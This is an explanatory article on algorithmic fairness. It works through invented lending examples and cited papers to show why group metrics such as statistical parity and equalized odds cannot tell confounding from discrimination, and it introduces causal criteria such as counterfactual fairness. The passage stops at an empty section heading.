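# Why statistical parity and equalized odds cannot separate confounding from discrimination, and the causal alternatives

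## The fairness metrics and the causal ideas behind the dispute

Algorithmic fairness is a field of computer science and statistics that studies how software affects decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job interview, a university place or bail. Its main concern is discrimination against groups that the law protects, such as those defined by race, sex or religion. Many of its tests are group metrics, which compare rates across groups, such as the share of each group that a lender approves. Causal criteria compare what happened to people with what would have happened had they belonged to a different group, which requires a model of how the data arose. The dispute is largely about how much people can infer from a difference in rates about its cause.

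Suppose a bank approves 56% of loan applicants from one religious group and 44% from another. One possible explanation is that the bank's loan officers or scoring software base decisions partly on religion itself. Another is that family wealth affects both religion and loan approval. People from wealthier families may be more likely to join the first group and to have the savings a bank wants to see, even though religion influences neither their wealth nor the bank's decision. A third explanation is that religion affects an intermediate variable that the bank uses, such as savings. If employers turn away members of the second group, those members save less, and a bank that looks only at savings will refuse more of them.

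The gap is twelve points in each case, but the remedy differs. If loan officers react to religion, they should stop. If family wealth explains the whole gap, ending religious prejudice would not change it. If employers' prejudice causes the gap by reducing applicants' savings, people disagree about whether the bank may keep considering savings.

### Four group metrics

Let $A$ stand for the protected attribute (the group), $D$ for the decision (1 for approval) and $Y$ for the true outcome (1 for repayment). The counts below describe 200 invented applicants, 100 from each group. They include whether the refused applicants would have repaid, which no real bank knows.

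| | Group 0, would repay | Group 0, would default | Group 1, would repay | Group 1, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 32 | 12 | 48 | 8 |
| Refused | 8 | 48 | 12 | 32 |
| Total | 40 | 60 | 60 | 40 |

Statistical parity, or demographic parity, requires the decision to be independent of the group:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=0) = P(D=1 \mid A=1).$$

Here the approval rates are 44% and 56%, so the bank fails.

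Equalized odds comes from Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It requires independence among people with the same true outcome:

$$P(D=1 \mid A=0, Y=y) = P(D=1 \mid A=1, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1.$$

For $y=1$ the formula compares true positive rates, which are 32/40 and 48/60, both 80%. For $y=0$ it compares false positive rates, which are 12/60 and 8/40, both 20%. Both pairs match, so the bank passes. It also passes equal opportunity, a weaker criterion from the same paper that keeps only the condition for $y=1$.

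Predictive parity turns the conditioning round and requires an approval to be equally reliable in both groups:

$$P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=0) = P(Y=1 \mid D=1, A=1).$$

Of the 44 approved applicants in group 0, 32 (73%) would repay, compared with 48 of 56 (86%) in group 1, so the bank also fails predictive parity. Many authors, including Ferrara (2026) in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, sort such metrics into families called independence, separation and sufficiency. Statistical parity is an independence metric, equalized odds is a separation metric, and predictive parity is a sufficiency metric.

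Equalized odds and predictive parity clash whenever the base rate $p$, the share of a group with $Y=1$, differs between groups, because Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the false positive rate (FPR), the true positive rate (TPR) and the share of positive decisions that prove right (PPV) obey one equation:

$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \cdot \frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}} \cdot \text{TPR}.$$

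If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but a different $p$, their false positive rates have to differ.

This result has few exceptions. *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination* (2022) names equal base rates and a rule that makes no false positives. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a parallel result for risk scores, as opposed to yes-or-no decisions, in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016), where the exceptions are equal base rates and perfect prediction. Equal opportunity alone can coexist with predictive parity, as *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out, but the groups' false positive rates then differ. To raise the reliability of approvals in group 0 to 86% while approving 80% of its good borrowers, the bank would have to cut that group's false positive rate to about 9%, compared with 20% in group 1.

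This arithmetic explains a public dispute over COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants on their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the developer, replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Both findings were correct. In the data from Broward County, Florida, that Chouldechova reanalysed, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so the error rates could not match at any cut-off where predictive parity held.

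Hardt and colleagues objected that statistical parity can rule out even a perfect forecast. A bank that foresaw every default would approve 40 people in group 0 and 60 in group 1, which would violate statistical parity. A perfect forecast always satisfies equalized odds. Chouldechova thought statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions, where the law may call for proportional numbers, but hard to justify for predicting crime.

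An analyst can compute all of these metrics from the joint distribution of $A$, $Y$ and $D$. Hardt and colleagues call any criterion with that property "oblivious". They chose such criteria because outside auditors often have nothing else to work with, and because going further takes assumptions about particular features that they wanted to avoid. However, these criteria cannot identify what caused a disparity. The invented bank passes equalized odds and fails statistical parity, but a regulator cannot tell from either result whether officers' prejudice, family wealth or employers' prejudice produced the twelve-point gap. Suk (2026) states in *Equality, Equity, and Causality in Fairness Research* that metrics of this kind can detect and describe a disparity but cannot uncover the mechanism behind it, even with unlimited data.

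### Diagrams, interventions and counterfactuals

To state the rival explanations exactly, researchers borrow a formalism that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed. A structural causal model has observed variables, unobserved background variables with a probability distribution, and one equation for each observed variable, which gives its value as a function of its direct causes and its background factors. Take three observed variables: the group $A$, savings $S$ (1 if the applicant has them) and the decision $D$. Let $U_A$, $U_S$ and $U_D$ be independent random numbers between 0 and 1 that stand for everything else about a person's life and application. The story about employers then becomes:

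- $A = 1$ if $U_A < 0.5$
- $S = 1$ if $U_S < 0.4 + 0.2A$
- $D = 1$ if $U_D < 0.2 + 0.6S$

In group 1, 60% of people have savings, compared with 40% in group 0. The bank approves 80% of applicants with savings and 20% of those without, so the approval rates are 56% for group 1 and 44% for group 0.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) derives a general formula for the gap from a model of university admissions with the same structure. If group membership raises the chance of having the intermediate variable by $\lambda$, that variable raises the chance of acceptance by $\beta$, and the decider also adds $\alpha$ for group membership itself, the gap is $\alpha + \lambda\beta$. For the bank, that is $0 + 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.12$. A bank with $\alpha = 0.12$ and $\lambda = 0$ would have the same gap, but all of it would come from the bank's direct use of group membership.

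A causal diagram of such a model shows only a node for each observed variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. The bank's diagram is $A \to S \to D$. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because an arrow only allows for an influence, which may turn out to be zero. Leaving out $A \to D$ means claiming that nobody at the bank reacts to religion.

The do-operator represents an intervention. To find $P(D=1 \mid do(A=1))$, the analyst deletes the equation for $A$, puts $A=1$ in its place for everybody, and leaves the other equations alone. (That the others may be left alone is itself an assumption, modularity.) The average causal effect of the group on the decision is

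$$P(D=1 \mid do(A=1)) - P(D=1 \mid do(A=0)).$$

In the employers' story it equals $0.56 - 0.44$, which is the whole gap. Religion causes the difference even though the bank never looks at it, so deleting the protected attribute from the bank's software would change nothing. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) attributes this familiar problem in credit scoring to variables that act as indirect channels.

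Now reverse one arrow, so that savings come first, as inherited wealth might:

- $S = 1$ if $U_S < 0.5$
- $A = 1$ if $U_A < 0.4 + 0.2S$
- $D = 1$ if $U_D < 0.2 + 0.6S$

The diagram is $A \leftarrow S \to D$. Approval rates are still 56% and 44%. But setting $A$ by intervention no longer changes savings, so the approval rate is 50% under both $do(A=1)$ and $do(A=0)$, and the causal effect is zero.

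An intervention describes a population, while a counterfactual concerns a particular person about whom something is already known. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) sets out three steps for computing a counterfactual. For example, we might ask whether the bank would have approved an applicant from group 0 who had no savings and was refused, had that person belonged to group 1. In the employers' story, the steps are as follows.

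1. Abduction: use the evidence to narrow down the background factors. No savings in group 0 means that $U_S$ lies between 0.4 and 1, and a refusal without savings means that $U_D$ lies between 0.2 and 1.
2. Action: replace the equation for $A$ with $A=1$.
3. Prediction: run the changed model with the narrowed background factors. The applicant would now have savings if $U_S$ is below 0.6, which has a chance of one in three. With savings, approval follows if $U_D$ is below 0.8, a chance of three in four. Without savings the bank refuses again. The answer is one in four.

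In the family-wealth story, the same applicant has the same lack of savings whatever their religion, so the answer is zero. No one can check either figure by observation because, as *Fair Enough?* (2023) stresses, nobody ever observes one individual in both states. The accuracy of both figures therefore depends on the equations.

### Confounders and mediators

In the family-wealth story, savings are a confounder, a common cause of the group and the decision. In the employers' story, they are a mediator, because the group affects savings and savings affect the decision. The two sets of equations give the following results.

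| | Savings as mediator | Savings as confounder |
|---|---|---|
| Approval gap in the data | 12 points | 12 points |
| Gap among applicants with equal savings | 0 | 0 |
| Average causal effect of group on decision | 12 points | 0 |
| Chance that the refused applicant would have succeeded in group 1 | 25% | 0% |

The models also give the same share of applicants for every combination of group, savings and decision, so recording savings does not help to choose between them. Long before the fairness debate, *Equivalence of the mediation, confounding and suppression effect* (2000), a prevention research paper, showed that mediation and confounding are statistically identical and can be distinguished only on conceptual grounds, such as which variable came first.

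The distinction affects whether an analyst should adjust for the variable. Ho (2025), in *Regression adjustment for causal inference*, gives medical researchers the standard advice: to estimate the full effect of group membership, they should generally adjust for confounders but not for mediators. Comparing applicants with equal savings yields an estimate of zero in both stories. That estimate is correct if the difference in savings comes from inherited wealth, but if it comes from prejudiced employers, the comparison removes the effect the analyst wanted to measure. Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, name two problems with the choice of control variables in discrimination studies: omitted-variable bias, when a relevant factor is left out, and included-variable bias, when an irrelevant one is included.

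Adjusting for a mediator may not even isolate the decider's own reaction to the group. Suppose thrift, which nobody records, helps people save and also impresses loan officers. Members of group 0 who have savings got them in spite of the employers, so on average they are thriftier than savers in group 1, and a comparison at equal savings mixes the effect of thrift with the loan officers' reaction to the group. *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020) gives this problem, called post-treatment bias, as the reason why researchers who want to permit some effects of the attribute use mediation analysis instead of simply conditioning on a variable that the attribute affects.

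A variable can also be a collider, which is a common effect of two other variables. *On the Need and Applicability of Causality for Fair Machine Learning* (Binkyte, Grozdanovski and Zhioua, 2022) gives the example of an audit of hiring for political bias that draws its data mainly from trade-union records. In this example, liberals join unions more often, and so do people who get the job, so union membership is a collider of politics and hiring. Looking only at union members creates a correlation between politics and hiring that employers did not cause.

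Writers on fairness often do not distinguish confounders from mediators. *Mediation Analysis to Investigate Differences in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis Stage*, a study of racial disparities in Louisiana, describes intermediary variables as "often referred to as mediators or confounders". *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (2018) lists an applicant's choice of university department under confounder variables, although gender may well influence that choice. Ferrara uses "confounding" when a legitimate feature such as education level correlates with gender, which leaves open whether gender affects education. The habit is understandable because both kinds of variable can account for part of a raw gap. In what follows, a confounder is a common cause and a mediator is something the attribute affects. The parts of a disparity are the direct effect, which runs straight from attribute to decision;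 the indirect effect, which runs through mediators; and the spurious effect, which comes from confounders and involves no influence of the attribute.

Sorting real variables by their causal role takes judgement. Plečko and Bareinboim's Standard Fairness Model separates variables that the protected attribute does not affect from those it may affect. For COMPAS, they put age and sex in the first group and prior offences in the second. They count age as a confounder in a looser sense, because age and race may share unrecorded influences, not because they think age causes race.

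Whether a variable is treated as a confounder or a mediator can determine the result. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) decomposes a gap of about 17 percentage points between men's and women's chances of a high income, treating relationship status and native country as confounders and working hours and occupation as mediators. It classifies most of the gap as spurious, mainly because of relationship status. That finding assumes that gender has no effect on relationship status, which is hard to defend because the relationship column in UCI Adult, a set of US census records commonly used in fairness research, includes the values "husband" and "wife". *Causal Humility* (2026), which uses the Adult data, lists relationship status among the variables open to more than one causal reading. If the first analysis had included an arrow from gender to relationship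 status, the part of the gap it attributed to relationship status would have counted as an indirect effect.

Race may have few genuine confounders. Kusner and colleagues expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded. Loux and Wankum argue in *Does race have confounders?* (2026) that education, income and existing illness, which health researchers routinely adjust for, are usually mediators of race, and that the root confounder is the race of a person's parents. Adjusting for parental race is difficult because it requires comparing children of different races within each category of parental race, and there may be hardly any. According to *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities*, a family's socioeconomic position at a child's birth may confound the effect of race, since earlier history shaped both, but most studies record people's socioeconomic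 position as adults, after race has had decades to affect it.

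## Why identical data can come from discrimination or from its absence

Suppose an auditor is examining a lender that accepts 60% of applicants from group 1 and 40% from group 0. The auditor knows each applicant's group and the lender's decision, and nothing else. Let $Z$ be a hidden yes-or-no trait, such as having wealthy parents, that 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 possess. If the lender looks only at $Z$, and accepts 70% of the applicants who have it and 30% of those who lack it, then

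$$P(D=1 \mid A=1) = 0.75 \times 0.7 + 0.25 \times 0.3 = 0.60,$$
$$P(D=1 \mid A=0) = 0.25 \times 0.7 + 0.75 \times 0.3 = 0.40.$$

This lender never reacts to the group, but a lender that ignores $Z$ and prefers group 1 could have exactly the same rates. Any number an auditor can compute from group and decision, such as a difference, ratio or correlation, would then be the same for both lenders.

Now suppose a lender considers $Z$ but also lowers every group 1 applicant's chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points. It accepts 50% of group 1 applicants who have the trait and 10% of those who lack it, so the group's overall acceptance rate is $0.75 \times 0.5 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.40$. Statistical parity holds, although every applicant in group 1 has a worse chance than an applicant in group 0 with the same $Z$.

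| Acceptance rate | Group 1, has $Z$ | Group 1, lacks $Z$ | Group 0, has $Z$ | Group 0, lacks $Z$ | All of group 1 | All of group 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender uses $Z$ only | 70% | 30% | 70% | 30% | 60% | 40% |
| Lender uses group only | 60% | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% | 40% |
| Lender uses $Z$ and penalises group 1 | 50% | 10% | 70% | 30% | 40% | 40% |

*Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) explains the masked case by splitting the parity gap into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part here is minus 20 points, and the part that runs through $Z$, whether indirect or spurious, is plus 20. The paper defines a stricter criterion, causal statistical parity, which requires each part to be zero, so this lender would fail it.

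A company could arrive at such a rule unintentionally. If engineers train software to be as accurate as possible while keeping acceptance rates equal, the software can meet that constraint by penalizing one group. Plečko and Bareinboim prove in their Fair Prediction Theorem that forcing the parity gap to zero during training almost never ensures that its causal parts are also zero.

They also imagine the problem in court. Rejected applicants sue a university because its admission rate for men is 14 points higher than for women. The university actually considers only the department. It admits 80% of applicants to science and 10% to arts and humanities, and 70% of men but only 50% of women apply to science. The plaintiffs' experts propose a different model, in which the department makes no difference and the university adds 14 points for being male. Both models yield the 14-point gap, but they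 are easier to tell apart than the two lenders because their admission rates differ. The rates for men and women are 59% and 45% in the true model, and 24% and 10% in the experts' model. Plečko and Bareinboim call a measure admissible for a type of discrimination if it is always zero when that type is absent. They prove that the parity gap is not admissible for direct, indirect or spurious discrimination.

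Whenever a decision depends directly on the group, a process in which the group has no effect could produce the same recorded data. A hidden trait could match the group exactly, and everything that seemed to respond to the group could respond to the trait instead. Changing a person's group while leaving the trait alone would then not affect the decision. So no calculation from recorded data can establish a direct effect unless the analyst has some reason to rule out hidden causes. Examples with ordinary variables are more persuasive, because a trait that matches the group exactly is hard to believe in and many people would object to a lender that used it.

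Exam designers have the same difficulty. Suk quotes the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's US guidelines, which state that it is often unclear whether a difference in results comes from a real difference in what the test measures, bias, or both.

### Two scenarios with the same distribution

Equalized odds also uses the true outcome, but it still cannot distinguish discrimination from its absence, as Hardt and colleagues showed in the paper that introduced the criterion. They describe two scenarios that many people would judge differently and choose numbers that make the data identical in both. They code the group $A$ and the outcome $Y$ as 1 or −1 to keep the formulas short. Here $Y=1$ means that the applicant repays a loan, and half of the applicants belong to each group.

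In Scenario I, the group affects repayment, and repayment affects a feature $X_2$, such as a record of financial activity. Another feature, $X_1$, might be the language an applicant speaks at home. It reveals the group but has no other connection with repayment. The equations are:

- $X_1 = A$
- $P(Y=y \mid A=a) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-2ay}}$
- $X_2 = Y + \text{noise}$, where the noise is normal with mean 0 and variance 1

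About 88% of group 1 and 12% of group −1 repay. The most accurate score a bank can build is $R^* = X_1 + X_2$, which equals $A + X_2$. An applicant from group 1 therefore scores two points higher than an applicant from group −1 with the same record. Hardt and colleagues say this score seems in a sense to be "profiling".

In Scenario II, the group affects income, $X_3$, and the chance of repayment depends on income alone:

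- $X_3$ for a member of group $a$ is normal with variance 1. Its mean is $a+1$ with probability $\dfrac{1}{1+e^{-2a}}$ and $a-1$ otherwise.
- $P(Y=y \mid X_3=x) = \dfrac{1}{1+e^{-2yx}}$

The most accurate score is now simply income, $R^* = X_3$, and a bank that uses it pays no attention to the group.

The paper also finds the best score that satisfies equalized odds, $\tilde R$. It is the record alone in Scenario I ($\tilde R = X_2$) and income minus the group in Scenario II ($\tilde R = X_3 - A$). By Proposition 6.1, $Y$, $A$, $R^*$ and $\tilde R$ have the same joint distribution in both scenarios. The proof compares the two distributions one factor at a time.

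1. The groups are of equal size in both scenarios.
2. Within group $a$, the score $R^*$ has the same distribution. In Scenario I it equals $a + Y + \text{noise}$. Since $Y=1$ with probability $1/(1+e^{-2a})$, the score is normal around $a+1$ with that probability and around $a-1$ otherwise. This is how Scenario II defines income.
3. Among people with the same score and group, the chance of repayment is the same. In Scenario II it is $1/(1+e^{-2r})$ for a score of $r$, by definition. In Scenario I, the odds of repayment for a member of group $a$ are $e^{2a}$ before the bank sees the record. By Bayes' rule, a record of $x_2$ multiplies those odds by the ratio of two normal densities, one centred on 1 and the other on −1, which works out at $e^{2x_2}$. The odds become $e^{2(a+x_2)} = e^{2r}$, and odds of $e^{2r}$ are a probability of $1/(1+e^{-2r})$.
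4. In both scenarios $\tilde R = R^* - A$, so once the other three variables match, this one does too.

Suppose the bank accepts everyone whose $R^*$ is above zero. The results below are the same whether it profiles applicants by group or looks only at their income.

| | Group 1 | Group −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate | 92% | 8% |
| True positive rate | 97.7% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 50% | 2.3% |

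The bank fails equalized odds and statistical parity in both scenarios. A sufficiency test, which requires that people with the same score repay at the same rate in each group, cannot separate the scenarios either, because $R^*$ passes it in both, by step 3. Hardt and colleagues point out that passing can be a sign that a score draws all the predictive power it can from group membership.

Giving the auditor the features hardly helps. In a spreadsheet with columns for $A$, $Y$, $X_1$, $X_2$ and $X_3$, the auditor would notice that $X_3 = X_1 + X_2$ in every row. $X_3$ might be real income, with $X_2$ computed by subtracting the group from it, or $X_2$ might be a real financial record, with $X_3$ computed by adding the group. The numbers are the same in both cases, so only someone who knows what the columns mean can tell which is true.

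### What happens when the bank enforces equalized odds

If the bank switches from $R^*$ to $\tilde R$ and keeps the cut-off at zero, it accepts 84% of the people who would repay and 16% of those who would default, in both groups. The share of correct decisions falls from 92% to 84%. These figures are the same in both scenarios, but the change means something different in each. For example, two applicants, one from each group, could both have a value of 0.5 for the feature that matters.

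| | Scenario I: both have a financial record of 0.5 | Scenario II: both have an income of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate score | Accepts group 1, refuses group −1 | Accepts both |
| Equalized odds score | Accepts both | Refuses group 1, accepts group −1 |

In Scenario I, the record is related to the group only through repayment. Among people with the same repayment outcome, the only link between group and score is therefore the term $A$ that the bank added. To satisfy equalized odds, the bank has to remove that term, which stops the profiling.

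In Scenario II, income affects the chance of repayment but does not determine it. People who repay have an average income of 2 in group 1 and 0 in group −1, because some people on low incomes repay and most of them belong to group −1. Equalized odds requires these two sets of borrowers to have the same distribution of scores. The bank can achieve that only by lowering every score in group 1 and raising every score in group −1. Both applicants with an income of 0.5 have a 73% chance of repaying, but the bank now treats them differently because of their group.

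Hardt and colleagues defend this correction, which they call predictive affirmative action, because the income score is more closely correlated with group membership than repayment is (0.83 versus 0.76 with these equations). Under the uncorrected score, reliable borrowers in group −1 are disadvantaged because the bank cannot recognise them. The correction shifts that burden to the bank, which then has a reason to collect better information. This is a serious argument for compensating a group, but a bank in Scenario I would not need it as a reason to stop profiling. The bank's data do not show whether the correction compensates a group or stops profiling. Hardt and colleagues themselves say that satisfying or violating equalized odds does not prove whether a system is fair, and they recommend the criterion as a way to find cases that deserve investigation.

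### From an intuition to a theorem

The example depends on readers feeling that the two scenarios differ morally. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla et al., 2017) gives a definition that separates them. A score exhibits unresolved discrimination if a chain of arrows leads from the protected attribute to the score without passing through a resolving variable, which is a variable that the attribute affects in a way people accept as non-discriminatory.

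Their Theorem 1 assumes that an analyst knows the full joint distribution of the protected attribute, the true outcome and all the features, and has already decided which variables are resolving. Even then, no observational criterion can in general determine whether the most accurate score exhibits unresolved discrimination. The same is true of the most accurate score that satisfies equalized odds.

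The proof reuses the two scenarios. Let $X_3$ be the resolving variable. In Scenario II, the group influences $R^*$ only through $X_3$, so there is no unresolved discrimination. In Scenario I, the bank builds $R^*$ from the group and the financial record, so the group influences the score without passing through $X_3$, which is unresolved discrimination. Because the two distributions are identical, any criterion that depends only on the distribution must classify both scenarios the same way, and so gets one of them wrong. For the equalized odds score $\tilde R$, the scenarios also differ if the outcome $Y$ is resolving. The group then influences $\tilde R$ only through $Y$ in Scenario I, but in Scenario II the bank subtracts the group directly, so only Scenario II has unresolved discrimination.

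Nobody would accept $X_3$ as a legitimate credential in Scenario I, because there it is only the record with the group added on. But recognizing this requires knowing how the column was produced, and the joint distribution does not contain that information.

### Faithfulness

Kilbertus and colleagues acknowledge a technical way around this problem. A causal diagram implies certain independences. In the diagram $A \to X_3 \to Y$, for example, knowing someone's group adds nothing to a forecast of repayment once income is known. Two diagrams are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. The two savings diagrams for the invented bank, $A \to S \to D$ and $A \leftarrow S \to D$, are Markov equivalent, which is why their data could match so easily. The diagrams for Scenarios I and II are not Markov equivalent, and their data match only because some variables happen to be independent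 in ways the diagram does not imply.

Faithfulness is the assumption that such coincidences do not occur, so that every independence in the data follows from the diagram. *Fairness criteria through the lens of directed acyclic graphical models* (Baer, Gilbert and Wells, 2019) illustrates a violation with two paths that cancel. Suppose each unit of $V_1$ raises $V_2$ by 3 and $V_3$ by 2, while each unit of $V_2$ lowers $V_4$ by 2 and each unit of $V_3$ raises it by 3. The total effect of $V_1$ on $V_4$ is $3 \times (-2) + 2 \times 3 = 0$, so the two variables are independent even though $V_1$ affects $V_4$ along both paths. The lender that used $Z$ and penalised group 1 is another example, because its penalty of exactly 20 points cancelled the advantage from $Z$. A penalty of 19 would have left a gap of one point.

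If analysts could rely on faithfulness, they could narrow the possible diagrams to one Markov equivalence class, which in some cases would settle whether a score exhibits unresolved discrimination. Exact cancellation seems unlikely in nature, so appealing to faithfulness looks like a strong reply to the theorem.

Kilbertus and colleagues answer that violations are unsurprising when somebody has designed the predictor. If a score equals the true probability of repayment given the features and the group, people with the same score repay at the same rate in both groups. Group and outcome are then independent at each score because engineers optimised the score, whatever the causal diagram looks like. Anyone who enforces equalized odds also creates an independence, in this case deliberately.

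Assuming faithfulness can therefore mislead an auditor. Suppose Scenario I holds and the auditor has data on $A$, $Y$ and $R^*$. The group and repayment are independent at each value of $R^*$, and the only faithful diagram in which the group comes first is $A \to R^* \to Y$. This matches the diagram of Scenario II, with the score in place of income, so the auditor would clear a bank that profiles. If Scenario II holds and the bank uses $\tilde R$, the same reasoning leads to $A \to Y \to \tilde R$, and the auditor would miss the group-based correction.

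Approximate cancellation can also hide discrimination. With 1,000 applicants in each group and acceptance rates near 40%, the standard error of the gap between the rates is about two percentage points, so an auditor could not reliably distinguish a penalty of 19 points from one of 20.

### Features that come before the outcome

The arrow from repayment to the financial record in Scenario I is odd if $Y$ is repayment of the loan the applicant is requesting, since the bank needs the record before it lends. Baer and colleagues argue more broadly that features usually precede the outcome and help cause it, and that equalized odds is the wrong requirement in such cases.

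The main example is a loan. Race affects hair colour and credit rating, and credit rating and the interest rate affect repayment. A forecast that uses hair colour violates equalized odds, as it should. But a forecast that uses only the credit rating also violates it, for the reason given in Scenario II. More surprisingly, so does a forecast that uses only the interest rate, which is unrelated to race in this example. Repayment is a collider of credit rating and interest rate, so comparing people with the same repayment outcome creates a link between the two, and therefore between the interest rate and race.

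Suppose, for example, that 75% of group 1 and 25% of group 0 have good credit, half of each group pays low interest, and people repay if they have good credit, low interest or both. A lender predicts that people with low interest will repay and that others won't. This satisfies statistical parity because the lender predicts repayment for 50% of each group. However, 57% of the people who repay in group 1 have low interest, compared with 80% in group 0, where more borrowers needed low interest to repay. The true positive rates therefore differ by 23 points, although the lender used nothing related to the group.

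To satisfy equalized odds in the loan example while using the credit rating, the lender has to engineer a cancellation. Baer and colleagues work this out for a model in which the credit rating $C$ has mean $\mu_a$ and variance $\sigma_a^2$ in group $a$, and the outcome, now a continuous quantity, equals $\beta C$ plus noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Let

$$\rho_a = \frac{1}{1+\sigma^2/(\beta\sigma_a)^2},$$

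which is the share of the variation in the outcome that credit ratings explain within group $a$. The best linear score that satisfies equalized odds is

$$R = \beta\,\frac{C-(1-\rho_a)\mu_a}{\rho_a} + \text{random noise}.$$

To satisfy equalized odds, the lender has to lower people's scores for belonging to a group with a high average rating, and add random noise to the scores of every group except the one whose outcomes are hardest to predict. The paper therefore concludes that equalized odds is "fundamentally unhelpful".

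Equalized odds works well in one exception, where an advertiser wants to show a programming job to web users who are likely to be programmers. Gender affects whether someone is a programmer, and being a programmer affects whether they visit Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site popular with programmers. Gender also affects visits to Pinterest, an image-sharing site, which in this example have no other connection with programming. Equalized odds allows the advertiser to use visits to Stack Exchange and rules out visits to Pinterest, which is what most people would want. This has the same structure as Scenario I. But Baer and colleagues think even this case is unrealistic, because the advertiser would normally observe only whether users click on the advertisement. If being a programmer is hidden, visits to Stack Exchange are still related to gender among people who click, and equalized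 odds fails again.

The critique shows that a violation of equalized odds is weak evidence of discrimination when features precede an uncertain outcome, because predictions made without discrimination will usually violate it. It does not refute the argument that banks should bear the cost of uncertainty, because that argument does not depend on anyone being at fault for the violation.

Baer and colleagues' own alternative, Parity by Signal, has a related weakness. It requires the score to be independent of the group among people with the same expected outcome given all the features and the group. They concede that this expected outcome is usually unknown. Even if the bank knew it, the criterion could not separate Scenario I from Scenario II. The expected outcome is a function of $R^*$ in both, so $R^*$ always passes, even when it profiles by group.

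### What more data would change

Collecting data on more applicants would only reduce sampling error, and the calculations in the two scenarios already assume that the auditor knows every probability exactly. Plečko and Bareinboim cite a general result, the causal hierarchy theorem, under which observational data alone almost never determine the distribution of counterfactuals.

Recording more variables can help a great deal. If the auditor knew each applicant's $Z$, the differences between the lenders would be easy to see. The lender that uses only $Z$ treats the groups alike at each level of $Z$, the lender that prefers group 1 does not, and the 20-point penalty becomes visible. In the university's lawsuit, admission rates by department would show that the experts' model is false. These comparisons are reliable only if no other hidden variable affects both the group and the decision, or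 both $Z$ and the decision. Binkyte and colleagues call the condition for group and decision ignorability. If it fails, part of what looks like discrimination may come from the hidden variable.

Even on that assumption, a test can sometimes provide evidence against fairness but be unable to confirm it. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) returns to the real case behind the lawsuit example, graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, in 1973. The university admitted 44% of male and 34% of female applicants overall, but similar shares of each within departments. The paper proves that if there is no confounding, a single test of conditional independence can be used for observational, interventional and counterfactual versions of fairness. Rejecting independence counts against all three. If the test does not reject it, the paper calls fairness "undecidable", because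 an unfair process can also produce independent data.

Researchers also try to infer the diagram from the data with causal discovery algorithms. Many of these rely on faithfulness or on other assumptions that are just as hard to check. *Causal Humility* reports that three such procedures, applied to the same features from the UCI Adult census data, gave different results on whether paths relevant to fairness were present, absent or unresolved.

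Information from outside the data can be more useful than another column. If dated records show that the bank obtained $X_2$ before anyone could have repaid, repayment cannot have caused it, and Scenario I is wrong as written. If payslips confirm that $X_3$ is income, nobody constructed it by adding the group to something else. The software's code would show whether it takes the group as an input, but not why applicants' incomes differ. Access to the code can be hard to get. Binkyte and colleagues describe *State v. Pickett*, a New Jersey criminal case involving DNA-matching software, in which independent experts confirmed that reverse engineering the program could take up to eight and a half years.

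## Counterfactual fairness, which bars any effect of the attribute

A bank that knew which causal story was true would still need a standard for judging its decisions. In 2017, Kusner and colleagues proposed counterfactual fairness, under which a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group.

Let $\hat Y$ be the prediction behind the decision, $X$ the recorded features other than the protected attribute $A$, and $U$ the background factors in a structural causal model. Write $p_{a'}(y \mid x, a)$ for the probability that a person from group $a$ with features $x$ would get the prediction $y$ if an intervention set the group to $a'$. A prediction is counterfactually fair if

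$$p_a(y \mid x, a) = p_{a'}(y \mid x, a)$$

for every prediction $y$, every record $x$ and $a$, and every other group $a'$. The left side gives the prediction as things are. The right side gives the result of abduction, action and prediction with the group changed to $a'$. Any feature that the group affects changes too, while $U$ stays fixed. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018), a later review by the same team, suggests thinking of $U$ as a description of a particular person at some point in time.

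Counterfactual fairness separates the two savings stories, even though their data are identical. By that definition, a bank that looks only at savings is fair if savings come from inherited wealth, and unfair if prejudiced employers reduce one group's savings. But the definition does not separate Hardt and colleagues' two scenarios, because the group affects the most accurate score in both.

One way to satisfy the definition is to use only variables that $A$ does not affect, directly or through other variables. These are the non-descendants of $A$, and Lemma 1 states that any function of them is counterfactually fair. To prove it, take a non-descendant $W$. Abduction gives a distribution for $U$ based on the person's actual record, and action replaces the equation for $A$. Neither the equation for $W$ nor the equations for its causes contain $A$ or anything $A$ affects, so the prediction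 step gives $W$, and any function of $W$, the same distribution for $a$ and $a'$. The background factors $U$ are also non-descendants, so a prediction based on $U$ alone is counterfactually fair.

### Why leaving out race can create unfairness

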